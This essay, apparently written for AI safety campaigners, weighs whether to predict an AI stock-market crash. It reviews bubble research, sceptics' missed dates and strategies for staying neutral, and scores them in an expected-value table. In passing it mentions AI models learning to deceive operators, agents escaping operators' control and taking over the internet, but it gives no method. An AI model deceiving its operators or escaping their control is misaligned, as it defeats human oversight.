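When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, several commentators suspected he had reasons other than safety. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the call might be sincere but thought a slowdown would also give the leading developers time to deal with problems caused by their own rapid progress. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, said that existential risk serves as marketing for Anthropic.

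EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), first published by The Conversation, gives the fullest account of the suspicion that AI companies want a pause for financial reasons. According to the article, the companies had spent enormous sums they had to earn back, good training data was getting harder to find, and data centres were difficult to build. A pause would let them concentrate on profits, and safety would be a convenient public explanation if their models stopped improving. It could also head off Sanders's ban on superintelligence and make it harder for smaller or Chinese rivals to catch up.

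The idea that progress had stalled now looks wrong, given METR's finding that Anthropic's work had sped up by October. The idea that the companies needed to save money is more plausible, at least for OpenAI, which had heavy losses. It fits Anthropic less well, because the company was in better financial health and about to sell shares to the public. If its chief executive had cared only about the sale, he would hardly have chosen that moment to say that AI agents might take over the internet. He might have thought that investors would like a responsible company, though, and outsiders can't be sure how he weighed these things.

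Critics who combine this suspicion with the charge of criti-hype can explain away any company's warning about AI, as an advertisement if money is pouring in or as an excuse if money is short. Either explanation may be right in a particular case, but someone who always has one ready will never learn anything from a warning, even a true one. Not every sceptic is like this. Shultz, for example, describes his doubts about AI as close to Zitron's and doesn't trust Anthropic at all, yet two days before Amodei's call he admitted that AI's part in solving a famous mathematical problem had made him waver.

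Amodei's motives matter more for predicting how long a slowdown would last than for deciding whether it is a good idea. A company that slows down to save money will speed up again when it has more. EconoTimes points out that competition with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and that AI companies are under even more pressure. A critic who says AI is overhyped may think the companies are lying, while a safety advocate may think they are sincere but forced to compete. Both can conclude that a voluntary promise isn't enough.

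The suspicion makes it harder for the two camps to trust each other, because safety advocates often use many of the same arguments as Amodei, some advocates used to work for AI companies, and some of their donors own shares in Anthropic. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, once said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. A critic who already suspects that AI safety is a sales technique will notice if a safety group praises the September essay and says nothing about who pays its staff.

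To address this, advocates can publish their donors' stakes in AI companies and say where they want stricter rules than the companies do. Attacking Anthropic whenever a critic is listening won't fix the problem. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Amodei's proposals for legislation one by one. They include testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Safety advocates want much the same, and critics such as Trent will ask who hires the evaluators. If a public agency chooses and pays them, and the company can't dismiss them, it matters much less whether Amodei asked for them out of fear or to save money.

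## Predicting a crash or staying neutral

Safety groups that choose their allies carefully can still damage their reputation by getting a public forecast wrong. A campaigner who tells a journalist in December 2026 that the AI bubble is about to burst has made a prediction anyone can check by looking at the Nasdaq. Few legislators can judge whether a model is learning to deceive its operators, so it is reasonable for them to use the campaigner's market forecast as a guide to whether to trust such warnings.

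Suppose p is the chance of a crash within whatever period the campaigner names. The forecast is worth making only if

p × (gain from being right) > (1 − p) × (loss from being wrong).

If an advocacy group's prediction of a crash has a one in three chance of being right, it is worth making only if the gain from being right is more than twice the loss from being wrong. But the gain would be small, because Ray Dalio and Ruchir Sharma have already said much the same and journalists would credit them first. The loss would be larger, since opponents of regulation could bring up the failed prediction whenever the group warned about anything else. Even a correct prediction could backfire if the public took the crash as proof that AI had never worked.

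### How often booms end in crashes

The economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for his work on share prices, doubts that anyone can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), using data on American industries from 1926 to 2014 and on foreign ones from 1985. They looked for industries whose shares had more than doubled in two years and had beaten the market by more than 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% within two years, according to LeCompte's *Equity Industry/Sector Price Run-ups and Future Returns*.

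They found 40 such booms in the United States, of which 21 ended in a crash and 19 didn't, according to the blog The Irrelevant Investor. Someone who had predicted a crash every time would have been right slightly more than half the time. Predicting a crash in health care shares would have been embarrassing. The shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by an average of more than 65% a year for three more years. At that rate, prices more than quadrupled over those three years (1.65³ ≈ 4.5).

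Correct predictions of a crash would also have looked wrong for a while, because the industries that crashed first rose by roughly another 30% on average, over about six months, after meeting the test. Fama was partly right. A sharp rise in prices made a crash much more likely, but it didn't predict unusually low returns on average, because gains in the industries that didn't crash offset the losses in the rest.

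Greenwood and colleagues could predict crashes better than a coin toss by looking at how prices had risen. Volatile prices, heavy trading and large sales of new shares helped to predict a crash. The sales of new shares are a bad sign for AI, because SpaceX and Anthropic broke the record for the largest initial public offering within six months of each other.

In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) extended the study to 2024 and got similar results with data from 1871 to 1938. They still conclude that booms don't reliably predict crashes. These findings are compatible because a crash probability of about one in two is far higher than usual but still too low to announce a crash with confidence.

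Goetzmann and colleagues also call bubbles "extremely rare", but they count a boom as a bubble only if a crash later wipes out the gains. By that definition, nobody can know that AI is a bubble until the boom is over. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) defines a bubble without requiring a crash, but says it can be hard to tell whether one is happening.

### A 97% chance of a bubble

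In November 2026, campaigners got a much more dramatic number to quote, an estimated 97% probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026. Marco Grotteria of London Business School, with Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge, had based the estimate on 170 years of *The Economist*.

*Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how a large language model went through about 796,000 articles and picked out some 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance. The model scored each of these for signs of a bubble, such as particular financial indicators and the intensity of speculative stories. The researchers then fed the scores into three statistical models that each weighted them differently. According to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), they examined 22 bubbles in ten countries,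 including the railway mania of the 1840s.

Only one of the three models gave 97%. Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) reports that the other two gave about 40%, which is still high by historical standards. The model that gave 97% gave 92% for the dot-com boom according to Sputnik, and 94% according to Wilkins. The articles in the archive stop in 2013, so the researchers had to extend the index by 13 years to reach the AI boom, and the result depends on how well they did that.

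The study also found that financial journalists' articles implied, on average, a 20% chance of a major collapse within the next six months, but collapses followed only 5.7% of the time. The implied chance never fell below 12%, and some warning of a bubble appeared in every month of the 170 years, according to a *Financial Times* passage quoted in *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026). A warning in the press therefore means little by itself. Grotteria and his colleagues argue that it becomes informative when journalists warn much more strongly than usual, and Sputnik reports that a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40–50%. That is impressive, but 22 bubbles is a small sample.

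Another study, by Robin Greenwood and Christian Stolborg, makes the press look less useful. According to Evidence Investor, it examined 5,306 episodes over 43 years in which a share boomed and then collapsed, and found that the bubbles weren't obvious beforehand and that the press rarely warned of them. The two studies' results probably differ because *The Economist* writes about whole markets, whereas many of the 5,306 episodes must have involved companies that few journalists were following.

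The 97% is easy to misquote. The study's figures measure how closely the present resembles past bubbles, and *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out that none of them is the probability of an imminent crash. *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) told business leaders to prepare for a crash, but its title claims much more than the estimate supports.

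To predict a crash, a campaigner also needs to know how long bubbles last. Suppose, as a guess, that a bubble has a one-in-three chance of bursting in any given year. If there is a 97% chance that AI is in a bubble, the chance that it bursts within a year is 0.97 × 1/3, or about 32%. With the other two models' 40%, it is about 13%. In either case, a campaigner who predicted a crash within the year would probably be wrong.

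An index built from articles is also a poor source for anyone trying to spread the bubble narrative. If campaigners persuaded journalists to write more about a bubble, the index could rise without any change in AI companies' earnings, and the campaigners might then cite the rise as confirmation.

### Sceptics who named a date

In his podcast episode *How The AI Bubble Bursts*, Ed Zitron called 2 August 2024 "Black Friday for the AI boom". The Nasdaq Composite closed at 16,776 that day. According to Xinhua, it closed at 24,187 on 4 December 2026, still 44% higher after two months of heavy losses.

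Servaas Storm predicted in December 2025 that the bubble would burst soon, and that prediction is harder to judge. The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then lost nearly 12% in a month, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). By early December the index was only slightly above its level a year before, so a saver who had taken Storm's advice and sold would have missed very little growth. But the market as a whole hasn't crashed by the standard Greenwood and his colleagues used, which was a 40% fall.

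Some companies have done much worse. Shares in Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres, fell on 4 December to their lowest price in more than three years. A sceptic who had warned only about the most indebted companies would look better now than one who had predicted that the whole industry would collapse.

Paul Krugman waited until prices were already falling. On 23 November, in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), he compared AI shares to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and just looked down. He relied partly on the "Buffett indicator", the total value of American shares divided by the country's annual output, which at the end of September was well above its dot-com peak. But he was less confident than he had been about the housing bubble twenty years earlier, and said he didn't understand the technology or the markets well enough to project AI companies' revenue himself.

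Shares rose that week, and on 4 December the Nasdaq was still a little higher than when Krugman wrote. He could still be right, since the dot-com crash also paused after its first large fall, but a crash is hard to recognise even while prices are dropping. On 25 November, shares fell steeply in the morning and recovered most of their losses by the close, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). A campaigner who had told a journalist that morning that the crash had come would have regretted it by the end of the day.

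Other sceptics avoid dates. The analyst Julien Garran called AI the biggest bubble in history but admitted he couldn't say when it would peak, according to eWeek's *One Analyst Says AI Is the Biggest Bubble in History*. The investment firm GMO (2026) wrote in January that investors' confidence would give way "sooner or later", but that the usual signs of a market top were missing. GMO was right about the signs, since the Nasdaq went on to new records. Its prediction about confidence can hardly be proved wrong, because it has no deadline.

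Professional investors have had the same trouble. Ray Dalio was warning about technology shares in 1995. *How to spot a bubble bursting* reports that the index rose by nearly 1,100% from 1995 to its peak in March 2000, then fell by more than 80%. Even at the bottom, prices were roughly twice as high as at the time of his warning. George Soros was closer on timing, but by 1999 his bets against internet shares had cost his main fund $700 million, and clients withdrew billions more.

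Julian Robertson also saw the crash coming but closed his fund just before it happened, according to CEIBS's *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?* A safety group has no clients to lose, but its donors and friendly legislators might not wait five years for it to be proved right.

### The advocates' own dates

Many people who worry about AI have forecast that AGI would arrive within a few years. One critic inside effective altruism, a movement that funds much of AI safety research, argued in late 2025 that an AI crash would be strong evidence against such forecasts. The critic hoped a crash would lead to the kind of soul-searching that followed the collapse of FTX.

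The critic also expected some people to excuse a failed prediction by reinterpreting it until it counted as correct, and others to keep moving the date, as Elon Musk has done every year with fully self-driving cars. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had already moved their estimate for AGI from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. In March of that year, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and when September came he said this was true of many teams at Anthropic but not everywhere.

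The critic was right about the habit but wrong about much else. The critic also argued that generative AI could do little of practical or financial value, but within a year Anthropic's quarterly revenue had reached almost $17 billion. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so Amodei's forecast was early more than wrong. That is a common defence, though, and Zitron could use it too if AI shares collapsed next spring.

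Others replied to the critic that safety work never depended on AGI being likely soon. The critic had cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But many of those experts might still have put the chance above 10%, and a 10% chance of something this dangerous would justify a lot of preparation. This is a good defence of the work, but it is less help to an advocate who told a legislator that AGI would arrive by 2027 without mentioning a probability.

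One commenter on LessWrong expected that people who had predicted AGI soon would look worse if a bubble burst than if their date simply passed. Some advocates might therefore be tempted to start talking about a bubble now, so that they would have been right about something if a crash came. Leicht thinks it is too late for this. He believes that Sam Altman called AI a bubble for the same reason, and that officials saw through it. When AI's supporters add caveats to their earlier claims, sceptics quote the caveats as further evidence of a coming collapse, so the hedging spreads the bubble narrative without protecting anyone.

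Advocates would protect themselves better by publishing probabilities instead of single dates and then keeping score. If a group gives ten events a 20% chance each, about two should happen. If none does, the group has probably been exaggerating, and it can say so before its opponents do. Many people have committed themselves to single dates, partly because those make better headlines.

### Three ways to stay neutral

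A campaigner who stays neutral about the bubble still has several options when the journalist calls.

The simplest option is to stay silent. A campaigner who declines to discuss markets can't be wrong about them. But the journalist who asked then calls someone else, and may write that AI is finished without mentioning its dangers.

A campaigner can still be quoted in the article with a conditional message, that the danger depends on what AI can do, whatever happens to share prices. Kelsey Piper made this case for Vox in August 2024, during an earlier round of doubts about AI. She argued that the case for AI safety was older than ChatGPT and rested on the fact that machines that reason as well as people seem possible, would be worth a fortune, and are being pursued by thousands of people who don't know how to supervise them. All of that would remain true if one company failed, and she thought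 the right reaction would be relief at having a little more time.

Piper also argued that not everyone needs to know whether AI companies are overpriced. An investor in an AI start-up cares a great deal whether the next model is six months late, but a legislator deciding how to supervise powerful AI needs a much longer view. She doubted that the public would separate the question of whether AI companies are overpriced from the question of whether AI safety is needed. If superintelligence didn't arrive within a few years, she expected to hear a lot of "it turns out we didn't need AI safety".

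The conditional message has become easier to defend since then. Piper thought the next generation of models probably wouldn't be powerful enough to be dangerous, so she had to rely on what later models might do. A campaigner can now also cite the break-in at Hugging Face.

A crash wouldn't show that dangerous models are impossible, but it might change when they arrive, so campaigners shouldn't claim that the risks have nothing to do with share prices.

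Campaigners can also have a view on who should bear the losses if prices fall, without predicting whether they will. Safety groups can contribute their understanding of what a failed AI developer would leave behind. In an American bankruptcy, the trustee's main job is to raise money for the creditors, and the company's most valuable asset might be the files that contain its models. A safety group could ask for a rule requiring any buyer to protect those files at least as well as the developer did. Such a rule would impose almost no burden if the developer survives.

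Campaigners who keep asking who would pay for a crash may sound as if they expect one. Hotel guests don't take an evacuation map as a forecast of fire. Campaigners can likewise show that they are preparing for a crash rather than predicting one by supporting the rule both when AI shares rise and when they fall.

A group that is neutral in public still needs a rough private estimate of the chance of a crash. In a discussion on LessWrong, one person who wanted to work on AI safety research said the bubble question hardly mattered, because they were already working as fast as they could. Another replied with a list of decisions that do depend on it, including how much money to keep in reserve and how strongly to stress "AGI soon" to policymakers. A charity that thinks there is a 30% chance of losing its largest donor next year should probably hire more slowly, and it can do so without publicly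 predicting a crash.

### Leicht's advice to lie low

Leicht has different advice for the period after a crash, when he expects safety policy to lose much of its credibility. He tells people whose reputations depended on bold claims about AI progress and investment to "do nothing", "go into hiding a little bit", and come back when the conversation picks up again.

He reasons that whenever a well-known forecaster appears after a crash, the audience remembers their earlier claims. Even a truthful explanation of those claims would only draw attention to them. He can wait because he expects AI to keep advancing, which would eventually prove the forecasters right.

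This is sensible advice about personal reputation, but it has a serious timing problem as a plan for a whole movement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law about five weeks after the WorldCom scandal broke, so anyone who kept quiet that summer would have missed the chance to influence it. Ramzanali already has proposals written for Congress and wouldn't wait for safety advocates to start speaking up.

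Leicht's advice also fits some advocates better than others. Someone who had said AGI would arrive by 2027 might help by avoiding television interviews for a few months. A specialist who tests whether AI agents can escape their operators' control has much less to explain, and could do those interviews instead.

### When silence misleads

There is also an ethical objection to lying low. People who believe AI could cause a catastrophe, but stop saying so because it has become embarrassing, let others conclude they have changed their minds. The same objection might seem to apply to staying neutral about a bubble, if a campaigner privately expects AI shares to collapse and lets savers keep buying them.

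But people don't have to announce everything they believe. A doctor at a dinner party who thinks another guest has bought bad shares can keep quiet without misleading anyone. If the guest is also the doctor's patient and has a suspicious lump, the doctor has to mention it, because the patient relies on the doctor to speak up about lumps and will take silence to mean there is nothing to worry about.

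Nobody relies on a safety group for investment advice, and savers can already hear about the bubble from Krugman and the Bank of England, who know more about it. But legislators do ask the group what AI models can do, and they would reasonably take its silence about the dangers after a crash as good news. So the objection is weak against neutrality about share prices but strong against Leicht's advice, at least if every expert on AI risk followed it at once.

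Neutrality can also be dishonest. If a foundation has sold its AI shares because it expects a crash, its director can't truthfully tell a journalist that the foundation has no opinion. The director could say that the foundation's opinion is no better than anyone else's and ask to return to AI agents, the agreed subject of the interview. If a whistleblower showed an advocacy group that a developer had invented its revenue, the group would have information that savers couldn't get elsewhere. It should take that information to a regulator or a lawyer, whatever its policy on talking about markets.

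### How each choice would fare

Over the next two years, AI shares may or may not crash, and AI's abilities may keep advancing or stall. The table compares three choices a safety group could make now. "Allying" means working with overhype critics on particular laws, such as liability for harm, without adopting their views on AI. "Neutrality" includes the conditional message. The scores, from −2 to +2, are rough guesses at how each choice would affect the group's standing with legislators.

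| What happens | Encouraging | Allying | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, capabilities advance | **0.** The group was right about prices, but its audience now thinks AI is harmless. | **+1.** Liability laws get easier to pass, though the allies dismiss the remaining danger. | **0.** The group has nothing to retract, but few people are listening. |
| Crash, capabilities stall | **+1.** The group was right about prices, and AI is less urgent. | **+1.** The allies are popular and the shared laws are still useful. | **−1.** The group gets no credit for the crash, and its warnings look exaggerated. |
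| No crash, capabilities advance | **−2.** Opponents use the failed forecast against warnings that matter more than ever. | **0.** The allies look foolish, but the shared laws don't depend on them being right. | **+1.** The group's warnings look sound and it has no failed market forecast. |
| No crash, capabilities stall | **−2.** The group was wrong about the market, and perhaps about AGI too. | **+1.** The allies were partly right, and AI products still need liability rules. | **0.** Any early AGI dates look bad, but nothing else does. |

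To compare the choices, a group has to decide how likely each outcome is. Suppose it gives a 30% chance to a crash with advancing capabilities, 10% to a crash with a stall, 50% to advances without a crash, and 10% to a stall without one. The expected score for encouraging is

(0.3 × 0) + (0.1 × 1) + (0.5 × −2) + (0.1 × −2) = −1.1.

The same sum gives +0.5 for allying and +0.4 for neutrality. That gap is too small to mean anything, and a group can do both.

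Encouraging bubble talk does badly because it loses so much if there is no crash. If the odds of a stall within each half of the table stay the same, encouraging it beats neutrality only when a crash within two years is more than 85% likely. The 97% estimate doesn't show that, because it is the chance that a bubble exists, not that it will burst within two years.

Someone who thinks the public would celebrate whoever predicted the crash could give encouraging bubble talk the full +2 in both crash rows. Encouraging it would then be the better choice only if a crash were at least about 56% likely. By comparison, 53% of the 40 American industries whose shares had doubled went on to crash.
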